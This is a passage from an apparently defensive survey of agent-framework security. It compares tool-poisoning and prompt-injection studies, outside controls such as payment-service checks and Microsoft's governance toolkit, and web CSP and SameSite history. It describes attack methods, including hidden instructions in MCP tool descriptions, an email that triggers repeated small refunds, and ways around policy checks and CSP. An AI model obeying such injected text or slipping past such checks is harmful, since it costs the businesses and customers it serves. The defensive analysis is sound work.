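A much larger study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), tested 45 tool-poisoning attacks on 18 models in 11 frameworks, plus a baseline that used an API with no framework. In tool poisoning, a malicious MCP server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description or replies. Each agent had access to one legitimate server, one malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret.

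Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, usually because the agent made a tool call that served the attacker. The success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1% in eight of the frameworks and 25.3% with the bare API, so an agent built on a typical framework was no safer than one built without a framework.

Three frameworks stood out, none of them because of a deliberate defense:

- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks reused the name of an honest tool.
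- AG2, a community-run offshoot of AutoGen, had a rate of 4.6%. Models still asked for the harmful calls, but AG2 rarely completed the ones that would have sent data out.
- In smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, the rate was 34.4%.

AG2's low rate may be misleading because the researchers didn't measure whether agents could still do their normal work. A framework that rarely completes outgoing calls might fail at legitimate ones too.

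The test setup also made some frameworks look more alike than they are. LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents normally fail or drop one tool when two have the same name. To keep the test going, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. This removed any accidental protection these five frameworks might have had, although Pydantic AI got credit for rejecting duplicates.

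Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems to four organizations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library wasn't the right place for validation. The MCP SDK's maintainers said that host applications should review tool calls, and Microsoft said that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's developer took a similar view but agreed to make its documentation clearer. The defense is missing everywhere partly because each maintainer expects someone else to provide it.

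They have a reasonable case against at least one solution, the researchers' scanner for suspicious descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Turned on by default, it would annoy many developers and still miss most of the attacks. Refusing duplicate tool names seems better, because a developer can fix a false alarm by renaming a tool.

### Framework effect against model effect

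Two more studies allow a comparison of the effects. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a genuine tool result from the wrong task, as a faulty cache might. An agent asked to cancel one customer's order could receive the details of another customer's order and cancel that order instead. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacked three ready-made agents, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, each running the same four models.

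The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest averages in each study.

| Study | What it measures | Gap between frameworks or agents | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain | Attacks refused | 21.5 points | 7.7 points |
| Naik and colleagues | Tasks done correctly | 1.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Successful attacks | 29.8 points, or 2.7 without the three outliers | 49.3 points |
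| Zhi and colleagues | Tasks that end in the wrong state | 7.9 points | 94.8 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Successful attacks | 22.2 points | 43.0 points |

The model matters more than the framework in every study except the one by Nguyen and Husain. The comparison favors models somewhat, because most of the studies tested more models than frameworks, and a larger group tends to have more extreme members. A better measure is how much of the variation each factor explains. Zhi and colleagues calculated about 74% for the model and less than 1% for the framework. The same calculation on the results of Bai and colleagues gives about 66% for the model and 19% for the ready-made agent.

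Even so, a model's safety depends on the kind of attack. Nova Pro refused more attacks than any other model in the university study, but was the most vulnerable of the 18 models to poisoned tools.

Ready-made agents probably differ more because they come with their own instructions, tools and permissions. *AgentHazard* (2026) found large differences between ready-made agents running the same model, and attributes them to instructions, permissions and the way each agent handles tools. Naik and colleagues gave every framework the same instructions and tools, and Zhi and colleagues delivered the wrong results through a common interface. This allows a fair comparison of the remaining code but removes many of the places where a default could matter. Automated tests also have nobody to answer an approval request, so they can't easily show the benefit of an approval step.

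Other tests found smaller differences. In *AgentCanary* (2026), the agents OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw had average security scores between 50.4 and 52.3. When *WebTrap Park* (2026) ran GPT-4o in four web-browsing agents, the scores ranged from 61.7% to 77.4%.

Averages across models can also hide large differences between frameworks. In *AgentCanary*, changing the agent moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, but no agent was best for every model. In *HarnessRisk*, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 12.6% of the time in Nanobot and 54.7% in OpenClaw. A company normally runs one or two models, so its choice of framework could matter a great deal even if the frameworks' averages are identical. The safest framework may change when the company upgrades its model, so it has to test the combination it plans to use rather than rely on a general ranking.

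The choice of framework may matter less to safety when the model is better. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that a framework's protections helped substantially only when the model was poor at resisting attacks. In the study of poisoned tools, only 0.4% of attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded, so no framework could have lowered that rate much. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar setups. Framework defaults probably matter most to organizations that use cheaper or older models.

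### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of a default. To do that, researchers could build an online shop's refund agent in several frameworks and attack it under three conditions:

1. With each framework's settings and usual design unchanged.
2. With the same safety controls switched off everywhere.
3. With those controls off and the agents passing work to each other in the same way.

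The third condition is practical because some frameworks, such as OpenAI's SDK, support more than one design.

Suppose the results for two frameworks looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Successful attacks, framework A | Successful attacks, framework B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Same controls off | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Same controls off, same design | 39% | 40% | 1 point |

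Defaults would account for 25 of the 30 points, architecture for 4, and other differences between the frameworks for 1. Repeating the experiment with several models would show how large the model's effect is and whether defaults matter more for weak models.

With three frameworks, three conditions, six models, 40 attacks and ten repetitions, this would take 21,600 runs. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full set of 9,720 combinations twice, so the size is manageable. The researchers would also need to include ordinary refund requests and have someone answer approval requests under realistic conditions, because otherwise a framework that never issues refunds could be rated the safest.

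This still wouldn't show what developers do with the defaults. For that, researchers could assign developers to frameworks at random, ask them to build the refund agent, and say nothing about security. Random assignment would prevent cautious developers from choosing the stricter framework. If 90% of the agents built with one framework had an approval step and 20% built with another did, ten developers per framework would probably be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could run the same trial with AI coding agents instead of developers for much less money.

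## Controls placed outside the framework

An online shop can put its refund limit in the payment service instead of in the agent. The limit then applies whichever framework the agent uses, even if it uses none. If organizations mainly protect themselves this way, the differences between frameworks' defaults matter much less than they seem to.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for a commercial agent: refunds above $50 require approval. Suppose the shop adopts this rule, and the email about the broken lamp again contains a hidden instruction to refund every order the customer has placed. The customer has placed 12 orders of $40 each. Every refund is under the limit, so a check on single refunds lets all 12 through, and the shop loses $480. To prevent this, the shop also needs a limit on the total, such as $50 per customer per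 day, and whatever enforces that limit needs a record of earlier refunds.

| Control | Who switches it on | Stops one refund of $400? | Stops twelve refunds of $40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Nobody; it comes with the model | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Cloud text filter | The developer | Only if it catches the hidden line | Only if it catches the hidden line |
| Cloud tool policy | An administrator | Only by blocking all refunds | Only by blocking all refunds |
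| Gateway | A central team | Yes, if it checks amounts | Yes, if it also tracks totals |
| Operating-system sandbox | Depends on the product | Only by blocking all refunds | Only by blocking all refunds |
| Check in the payment service | The shop's programmers | Yes | Yes |

### Safety training at the model provider

A model's safety training applies in every application that calls the model, and no framework setting turns it off. Training can make a large difference. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, a test that includes an airline's customer service agent, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%. This fits the earlier tests, in which the model usually mattered more than the framework.

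But one run in five still broke a requirement, and the shop can't tell in advance which one will. Newer models probably do better, but training can't teach a model the shop's own refund limit, so the developer has to put it in the prompt. As Microsoft points out, the prompt is in the same stream of text as customers' emails and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. The model also has no record of what it refunded in other conversations unless the application includes that information.

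A provider can add filters that check the text going into and out of its model. These filters have the same problem, because the provider doesn't have the shop's order history.

### Cloud filters and tool policies

Cloud platforms let an organization set rules for many agents at once. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes how this worked on Azure in November 2026. Developers configure guardrails, such as filters for harmful content and prompt injection, and Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, applies them while the agent runs. Administrators can set requirements for those guardrails through Azure Policy. They can also restrict which models, types of tools, MCP servers and network destinations agents use.

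An organization can choose to use Azure Policy to make a control mandatory for its developers. A single administrator could require a prompt injection filter for 200 agents built by 30 teams, whatever each team's framework does by default. But someone has to define and assign the policy first. Some policies check only how an agent is configured, and Microsoft provides separate controls that enforce limits at runtime.

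None of these restrictions limits the size of a refund. The shop has to allow its refund tool and the connection to the payment service, and both then work for $400 as well as for $40. Foundry's spending budgets limit what the shop pays for AI models, not what the agent pays customers. A text filter might catch the hidden line in the email, but not the model's own mistake, such as typing an extra zero. Microsoft acknowledges that such filters often check text without information about which tool is about to run.

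Foundry also has a managed policy engine that applies fixed rules to agents on different frameworks and clouds. The engine could presumably check a refund's amount, but someone at the shop would still have to write the rule.

### Gateways between agents and tools

When the agent calls a refund tool through a gateway, the gateway receives the tool's name, the order number and the amount. It can reject refunds above $50 without changes to the agent's code. To enforce the daily limit, it also has to record each customer's refunds or look them up.

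A limit on the number of calls is a poor substitute. If the gateway allowed only one refund an hour across the whole shop, the attacker would get $40 instead of $480, but every other customer would have to wait for a refund.

Microsoft's AI Gateway offers monitoring and limits on requests and tokens, but these apply only to traffic that passes through it. A framework's examples can affect whether an outside control like this works. In the introductory examples for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool is a Python function inside the application, so calling it doesn't involve a gateway. A developer who builds the refund tool this way, and has the function contact the payment service directly, bypasses the gateway without meaning to.

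The shop can close this gap by giving the payment credential only to the gateway. A refund function that bypasses the gateway will then fail, and the developer will find out during testing.

### Sandboxes and permissions

An operating-system sandbox could stop a malicious script from reading other customers' files or sending them to an unknown server. But the refund agent has to reach the payment service, and the sandbox can't easily distinguish an encrypted request to refund $400 from one to refund $40.

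Access permissions are more precise but still limited. A new account can usually do very little until someone grants it access, but a busy administrator may grant too much. Microsoft also argues that permissions ignore context. A credential for posting to the chat service Slack may be safe for sharing a meeting summary, but not after the agent has read a confidential document.

That criticism is right for rules about what an agent has read, but a refund limit doesn't depend on the conversation. The payment service can enforce it with ordinary code:

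```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    customer = find_customer(order_id)
    with lock(customer):
        total = refunded_today(customer) + amount
        if total > 50 and not staff_approved(order_id, amount):
            return "This refund needs staff approval."
        return pay_refund(order_id, amount)
```

In the attack, the first refund succeeds. The second would bring the total to $80, so the code refuses it, and the shop loses $40. The function looks up the approval in the shop's own records because, if the model could supply it as an argument, a prompt injection could make the model claim that a manager had agreed. The lock makes the function handle one refund at a time for each customer. Without it, 12 simultaneous requests might all go through because the customer's total for the day was still zero when each was checked.

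Hong and colleagues examined the requirements in three benchmarks and judged that fixed checks like this could enforce 74% of them. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those, or about 70% of all the requirements. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20 to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. The checks prevented these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as without them. This may be because an agent can learn from a refusal what went wrong and try something else.

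The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general, because these benchmarks had unusually clear rules. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks and found that 85% had no rules precise enough to verify. An instruction like "be sensible about refunds" is too vague to turn into code. Even a clear rule, such as refunding only damaged goods, can require someone or something to judge whether an item is damaged.

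### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Writing a separate check for every tool takes work, and a large company may have agents in several programming languages and frameworks. In April 2026, Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for this problem, announced in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit checks each action against a policy before it happens and allows or denies it.

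It comes in five languages, but with different functions in each. This table is based on the version from April 2026, as documented by Microsoft:

| Function | Python | .NET | TypeScript | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checks, agent identity, audit log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privilege levels for agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kill switch | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
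| Ready-made connections to frameworks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Policies in the Rego or Cedar languages | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The product was intended to make protection independent of language, but it began with some of the same gaps as the frameworks. It had no Java edition. A TypeScript team could check refunds against a policy, but had to write the code that connected the check to its framework.

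Even the table overstates how widely the controls are available. The same document lists privilege levels and the kill switch as available only in Python. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the privilege levels were placeholder code until version 3.6.0 in May. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed since then, because version 4.0.0, released in June, added checks on database commands in the four languages other than Python. It also fixed ways to bypass authorization in the toolkit itself, which shows that an outside control needs updates as much as a framework does.

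Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists connections to about a dozen frameworks and platforms, including LangChain, CrewAI, Google ADK, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK. With Microsoft's own Agent Framework, a developer registers the toolkit once, and the toolkit then checks every tool call. For LangChain, the developer wraps the agent in two or three lines of code. OpenAI's SDK uses hooks that run when the agent calls a tool. Each connection relies on the points where the framework lets outside code run, so the toolkit probably can't check tool calls that bypass those points.

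The toolkit can also run as a sidecar, a separate process beside the agent. This should work with any framework, but the sidecar doesn't intercept tool calls by itself. The agent's code has to request a decision from it for each call, and if a programmer forgets to include that request for the refund tool, refunds go through unchecked. Microsoft planned to add automatic interception later.

No controls are on by default, because a developer has to install the toolkit and give it policies. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded. A dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies everything the policies don't explicitly allow, and it planned to add a warning for missing policies. The toolkit does deny an action if an error occurs during the check.

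The toolkit adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. A policy check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds for a single agent, although messages between agents on different machines can take 5 to 50 milliseconds longer.

A policy can also behave differently in different programming languages. In the early versions, identifiers for Python and .NET agents began with `did:mesh`, while those for TypeScript, Rust and Go agents began with `did:agentmesh`. A refund limit that the shop wrote for all agents with `did:mesh` identifiers would cover the Python agent but not the TypeScript one, which could then refund any amount outside strict mode. Microsoft planned to use a single format from version 4.0.

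Microsoft's newer policy layer, intended for version 5.0 of the toolkit, deals with this more thoroughly. The *Agent Control Specification* describes a shared core, written in Rust, with SDKs for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust. It lists no SDK for Go, which the older toolkit supports. The application can request a decision from the core at eight points, including before the model runs, before a tool runs and after a tool returns a result. In Microsoft's example, a Python program and a Node.js program load the same policy file, and both block an email to someone outside the company.

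For the refund agent, the policy could send any refund above $50 to a person. The daily limit is harder to enforce because the core keeps no state between decisions, so the application has to report how much the customer has already received each time. Suppose the Python agent reports this total and the Node.js agent doesn't, and the policy allows refunds unless the total is too high. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing value doesn't apply, so with the same policy file, the Python agent stops after $40 and the Node.js agent pays out $480. A more careful policy would deny any refund that arrives without a total.

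The toolkit also checks actions one at a time, so an agent that is allowed to read the customer database and to post on Slack can post the customer list on Slack. Microsoft documents this and other limitations. But Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* reports that the project has 4,328 GitHub stars, and many of the people who starred it may never read that documentation.

### Safeguards in 157 open-source agents

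*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examines which controls developers add in practice, based on the code, documentation, settings and tests of 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Most of the agents had some safeguards, but they often lacked the one that a particular risk called for.

| What the agent can do | Projects | Most relevant control | Share of those projects with it |
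|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | Sandboxing or isolation | 69.6% |
| Read or change files | 153 | Sandboxing or isolation | 69.9% |
| Use passwords and keys | 155 | Protection of secrets | 63.9% |
| Control a browser | 119 | Limits on websites and browser data | 73.1% |

By comparison, 92.6% of the projects that run commands had "approval and authorization controls". But this category includes a password on a local API as well as an approval step, so the share of agents that ask a person before running a command is probably lower.

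A control may also protect only one way of reaching an action. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects (78.3%) in which an action that the agent checks in interactive use might be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. They treat these as situations to review, not confirmed flaws. The shop could have this problem if its agent asked for approval in chat but an overnight job called the same refund function without approval. The researchers recommend attaching controls to whatever needs protection instead of to each interface. A check in the payment service does this, since both the chat agent and the overnight job must go through it.

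Tests were the weakest area. Most projects (87.3%) had conventional software tests, but only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Of the 45 projects where the researchers saw a way for untrusted text to influence an action, only one had tests for such attacks.

These figures describe what a repository contains, which can differ from what protects a running agent. A company might use its own locked-down container to run one of the 45 or so agents that lack a sandbox, and the study would not count that protection. Conversely, a sandbox in an agent's code may be off by default. The researchers used a language model to help find evidence, and they didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed. The sample contains many coding agents, so the percentages may not hold for agents that serve customers.

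### From framework to cloud

Controls outside the framework reduce an organization's dependence on it, but some make the organization dependent on a cloud provider instead. An Azure Policy rule covers agents on Azure, whatever framework they use. If the organization moves its agents to Amazon's or Google's cloud, it has to recreate that rule with the new provider's tools.

The Agent Governance Toolkit is more portable. Its core works without Azure or even an internet connection, it stores policies in standard formats, and it can use Amazon's and Google's systems for identifying agents. But Microsoft says the toolkit integrates most tightly with Foundry, so customers of other clouds have more to set up themselves. The check in the payment service doesn't depend on any AI vendor, and it also works for ready-made agents, whose frameworks the shop can't change.

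The more common outside controls are, the less a framework's default can add. In the earlier invented example, switching on framework B's default raised coverage from 28.5% to 52.5%, a gain of 24 points. If 60% of deployments in every group have an equally good control outside the framework, coverage starts at 71.4% and B's default raises it to 81.0%, a gain of 9.6 points.

This assumes that outside controls are equally common among careful and careless organizations, which is unlikely. A bank with a security team may have both a gateway and a developer who switches on approval steps, while a small shop has neither. If none of the agents that B's new default would protect had an outside control, the default would still add the full 24 points. Defaults therefore probably matter most for small organizations with nobody to configure a gateway or write an Azure policy.

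The 60% is probably optimistic too. At most 45% of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed isolated their agents or limited them to reading data. Stack Overflow's figure for blocking unapproved changes is higher, but it doesn't separate outside controls from those built into a coding tool or framework.

Controls outside the framework also differ in whether they apply by default. Safety training applies to everyone who uses a model, but most of the others protect only the organizations that set them up. For example, the shop's best protection against the refund attack is a few lines of code that no vendor can turn on for it.

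## Content Security Policy: a web protection each site had to switch on

The web has had a control of this kind, Content Security Policy (CSP), for about 15 years. CSP lets a website tell browsers which scripts may run on its pages, but a browser enforces nothing until the site sends a policy. By 2025 about 22% of sites sent one, and most of those policies did little against the attack that CSP was meant to stop. In 2020, by contrast, Chrome's developers changed a default for cookies, and most Chrome users had the new protection within six months.

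### A script in a product review

A web page mixes text with code, and a browser normally runs any script it finds in the page, whoever wrote it. Suppose the online shop displays customers' reviews, and someone posts a review that says "Lovely lamp" followed by a script. If the shop's software inserts the review into the page unchanged, the script runs in the browser of every customer who opens that page. The script can read whatever the customer can see and place orders from the customer's account. This attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

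In both XSS and prompt injection, software treats a stranger's text as instructions. Web frameworks usually prevent XSS by converting characters such as `<` into harmless text, but an attacker needs only one gap. According to Google's *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (2016), the company had paid researchers over $1.2 million in two years for reporting XSS bugs in its applications. CSP is a second line of defense for when developers leave a gap.

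### A weak policy and a strong one

A site sends its policy in a header, a line of settings that accompanies the page. Here is a weak policy for the shop:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https: 'unsafe-inline'
```

The `script-src` part lists where scripts may come from. `'self'` means the shop's own server, and `https:` means any server with an encrypted connection, including the attacker's. `'unsafe-inline'` allows scripts written directly into the page, such as the one in the review. This policy blocks little except functions that turn text into code, such as `eval`, and scripts from unencrypted servers.

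A strong policy looks like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qz41xP' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
```

The nonce is a random value that the server generates each time it sends the page. The server also adds it to the shop's own script tags, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. Someone who puts a script in a review can't know the value in advance. `'strict-dynamic'` lets a trusted script load further scripts, which a map or payment form may need to do. The last two settings block plug-ins and stop injected text from changing where the page loads its scripts from.

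| What the page contains | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| A script typed into a review | Runs | Doesn't run |
| A tag in a review that loads a script from the attacker's encrypted server | Runs | Doesn't run |
| Code that a review attaches to a broken image | Runs | Doesn't run |
| The shop's own script, with the nonce | Runs | Runs |
| The shop's own script, if a developer forgot the nonce | Runs | Doesn't run |

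Many sites avoid strong policies because developers can forget to add a nonce to a script. The browser can't distinguish the shop's unmarked script from an attacker's, so it blocks the script, which can break the checkout page. A weak policy rarely breaks anything because it blocks so little.

### Adoption since 2011

Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, shipped the first experimental versions of CSP in 2011. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) found a policy on only 0.16% of the roughly one billion hostnames in a Google search index. The *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, HTTP Archive's regular survey of the web, puts the share of sites with a policy at 18.5% in 2024 and 21.9% in 2025. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found policies on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites (20.8%) in June 2026.

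Many of these policies have nothing to do with scripts. The most common one in Web Almanac's data, for example, only makes browsers use encrypted connections. The six most common policies make up about 66% of CSP headers on mobile pages, and none of them lists permitted sources of scripts, so at most about 34% of headers can contain such a list. Among policies that do, 92% include `'unsafe-inline'`.

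Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of sites that restrict scripts without `'unsafe-inline'`:

0.219 × 0.34 × 0.08 ≈ 0.6%

This estimate leaves out some sites that should count. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* explains that modern browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` if the policy also has a nonce, and that Google's Cloud Console includes both so that very old browsers still work. About 20% of the policies with a script list use nonces. Even if all of those also contain `'unsafe-inline'`, counting them raises the estimate only to about 2% of sites.

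Report URI found nonces on 5.1% of the sites in its crawl of the million most popular. So probably no more than about one site in 20 has a policy that would stop the script in the review.

### Why 94.7% of policies failed

Many sites had a policy that gave them little protection. In the 2016 study, Weichselbaum and colleagues, all at Google, searched about 106 billion pages and found CSP on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Many hosts shared a policy, so there were 26,011 different ones. An automated check found that an attacker who had found an XSS flaw in a site could bypass 94.72% of these policies. Of the hosts with CSP, 99.34% got no benefit against XSS.

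The figure for hosts is higher partly because five e-commerce applications accounted for a million hosts but used only a few policies. Alibaba alone had switched on CSP for its small shops with the same policy on more than 600,000 hosts. Only about 11,000 hosts in the whole study got any benefit from CSP, so Alibaba's policy can't have protected its shops from XSS.

Weichselbaum and colleagues looked at enforced policies that tried to restrict scripts, and looked separately at the strictest of those. A policy can have several weaknesses.

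| Weakness | All 22,425 script policies | The 2,437 strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Allows inline scripts, with no nonce | 87.6% | 0% |
| Allows scripts from any host | 21.5% | 0% |
| Allows a host that an attacker can misuse | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| Doesn't restrict plug-ins | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one of these | 94.7% | 51.0% |

Inline scripts were the most common problem. Many older pages contain dozens of small scripts, such as code attached to a button, and a team has to find and rewrite them all before it can remove `'unsafe-inline'`. Report URI, which sells a service that collects information about what pages run, calls keeping the setting "the rational choice" for a team that can't see everything its pages run. Despite the company's commercial interest, the difficulty is real. Google's own homepage still has its strict policy in report-only mode, where browsers report violations but don't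 block them.

Third-party code was the next problem. A shop might load scripts for analytics, advertising and maps from other companies' servers, and those scripts may load others from elsewhere. The median policy permitted 12 hosts, and one permitted 512. Every permitted host has to be free of anything an attacker could misuse, even though its operators may never have heard of the shop.

An attacker can get around a policy through a permitted host that offers JSONP, an older way of sharing data between sites. With JSONP, a page loads the data as a script and chooses the name of the function that receives it. If the shop permits such a host, an attacker can post a review that loads data from it, with malicious code in place of the function name. The host sends the code back in its reply, and the browser runs it because it came from a permitted source.

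Of the 15 hosts that policies permitted most often, 14 had a weakness of this general type, though two of them were dangerous only if the policy also allowed `eval`. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, so the company had contributed to the problem it was measuring. Fixing a few hosts wouldn't have helped much. The ten worst were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but if those ten had been fixed, attackers could still have bypassed 66% through other permitted hosts.

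Google had the same trouble with its own list. In February 2015 it added a policy to part of Google Maps with 4 million monthly users. Engineers had to make five major changes to the policy that year as the application changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses and still included a JSONP service. The engineers then replaced it with nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`, and hadn't needed to change the policy again by the time they published the study. They had invented `'strict-dynamic'`, so they were promoting their own proposal, but they had tried both approaches on the same application.

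### Google's automatic nonces and Trusted Types

Google then moved most of this work from its product teams to its frameworks. Weichselbaum (2024) warns in *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* that asking hundreds of teams to add CSP "will likely yield bypassable CSPs". Google's hardened frameworks, which run more than 300 of its public applications, instead send a strict policy and add the nonces automatically.

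A framework can put nonces only on scripts from the developer's template because it assembles the page and has the template and the customer's review as separate pieces. The browser receives the finished page and can't distinguish the template's scripts from any in the review.

Older applications took more work. Google's security engineers converted many of them in bulk, and 166 services began enforcing a strict CSP in 2023. By July 2024, over 900 applications, including internal ones, were enforcing one.

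With `'strict-dynamic'`, if the shop's own script loads another script from an address that an attacker can influence, the browser allows that script to run. Over 60 browser functions can also turn ordinary text into code. For example, the shop's search page might take the customer's search term from the page address and insert it with `innerHTML`, which treats it as part of the page's code. An attacker could then send customers a link with malicious code as the search term.

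A CSP setting called Trusted Types makes these functions reject ordinary text and accept only special objects, which the application can create in one central place that a security team can review. Google (2020) introduced this in Chrome 83, and by 2024 it enforced Trusted Types on about 600 of its applications. PortSwigger reports that more than 130 services got the protection through Google's main framework in two years, but also quotes a warning that the central code can contain mistakes.

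Few other sites have adopted Trusted Types. Report URI found the setting in 0.2% of policies. Web Almanac found it in more than 12% of CSP headers on mobile pages, but that figure comes from the same header repeated across many sites, and Web Almanac has no direct explanation for it. A single company's software probably adds the header, since thousands of site owners are unlikely to have written it independently.

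Around 2020, Google was finding more than 100 XSS flaws a year in its web applications. tl;dr sec's *Google's Secure-by-Design Web Framework, AI-powered Phishing, How Palantir Secures Source Control* quotes Google engineers who put the number at about one a year across hundreds of services that fully use the recommended frameworks. These two figures cover different sets of applications, but Report URI gives company-wide figures, in which XSS fell from 30% of Google's payments to outside bug hunters in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023.

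CSP deserves only part of the credit, because the same frameworks also convert dangerous characters in text and check code for unsafe functions before it runs. The numbers also come from Google itself, and few companies have engineers who can rewrite hundreds of applications.

### Django and Rails

Most developers depend on public frameworks. Django, for Python, and Ruby on Rails both support CSP, but neither turns it on by default.

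Django's developers were discussing the feature in 2014, in Django's *Add support for Content-Security-Policy (CSP) to core*. Version 6.0 added it 11 years later (Django, 2025). A developer has to activate a component and write a policy. To use nonces, the developer must also change another setting and add the nonce to each script tag in the templates. Version 6.1 added a shortcut that makes this somewhat easier. Pages with nonces also can't be cached, because visitors would get an old nonce. That may be inconvenient for a shop that wants to send everyone the same stored copy of its product pages.

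Rails generates a policy for new applications but comments it out, so it has no effect until a developer activates it. In the forum thread *Improper defaults in generated Content Security Policy*, a developer activated it and added a script from an unrelated website. The browser ran the script because the policy permits scripts from any encrypted server. The policy blocks scripts typed directly into a review, but an attacker can get around this by putting the script on such a server and linking to it.

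The example in Ruby on Rails' official documentation, *Action Dispatch Content Security Policy*, has the same rule. One reply in the thread, based on research by Claude, traces the rule to settings Twitter used around 2013. The developers in the thread agreed that it should change.

The first example in Django's guide is much stricter, because it allows content only from the site's own server and blocks inline scripts. A shop that copies it loses its outside analytics, and possibly its payment form, until a developer adds them to the policy. Copying the Rails example is less likely to break the shop, but gives it little protection.

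*A very compatible default CSP for Rails projects*, by the Rails consultancy makandra, offers a policy that should "just work" for almost all applications. It uses `'strict-dynamic'` but allows `eval`. As a compromise, Rails or Django could switch on a policy like this for new applications only and add the nonces automatically, as Google's frameworks do. Existing sites would keep working, and new ones would have few old scripts to rewrite.

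Website builders can adopt CSP more easily because they control most of the code on their customers' sites. According to Web Almanac, about 96% of sites made with GoDaddy's builder have a CSP, as do nearly all LiveJournal blogs. Having a CSP doesn't mean the policy is good, as the Alibaba shops show.

### The cookie default that Chrome changed

When a customer logs in, the shop gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. Browsers used to send it even when another website triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore submit a hidden form that ordered ten lamps, and the shop would accept the order because it came with the customer's cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

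Labeling the cookie `SameSite=Lax` prevents this. The browser still sends the cookie when the customer follows a link to the shop, but not when another site submits a form. Chrome's developers made this the default for unlabeled cookies in Chrome 80, released in 2020. Sites that needed the old behavior could label their cookies `SameSite=None; Secure`.

The change could break logins, because some login services send the customer back to the shop by submitting a form, and under the new rule the browser would not send the shop's cookie with that form. Chromium's *SameSite Updates* describes a temporary exception that let unlabeled cookies accompany such forms for two minutes after the shop set them. Companies could also restore the old behavior in their employees' browsers, which Chromium promised to allow until at least July 2021.

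Chromium tested the new rule on half the users of Chrome's early test versions from October 2019, and began a gradual rollout to ordinary users in February 2020. In April it reversed the change because of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Chromium's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) announced. PortSwigger reports that Chromium wanted to avoid disrupting banking, online groceries and government services. The rollout resumed on July 14, as Chromium's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) had announced, and by August 11 it targeted everyone on Chrome 80 or later. Chrome on iPhones was not included, and Android apps that display web pages followed later.

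Chrome's developers could do this because one rule suits most sites. A shop rarely needs its login cookie sent with a form submitted from another site, and if it does, the shop can fix the problem with a short label. The browser can apply the rule without any information about the shop's code. Weichselbaum considers injection much harder to fix in the browser itself, which is why browsers offer CSP as an opt-in.

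Sites are much less likely to have a protection if their owners must switch it on, even when doing so is easy. Of the 314,878 sites that set cookies in Report URI's crawl, only 802 used the `__Host-` prefix, a free protection that mostly requires renaming the cookie. By contrast, 44% of all responding sites had encryption designed to resist quantum computers, because Cloudflare and Google had enabled it by default.

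### Agent controls that resemble CSP or SameSite

Like a site's CSP, an agent's permissions have to fit what it does. The shop's agent needs to issue refunds, while an agent that summarizes news does not. If a framework's maintainers wrote one list of permitted tools for everyone, they would have to allow almost everything or break many agents. The Origin check in the MCP libraries is more like SameSite. It depends on where a request comes from and hardly at all on what the server does, so most developers can leave it on.

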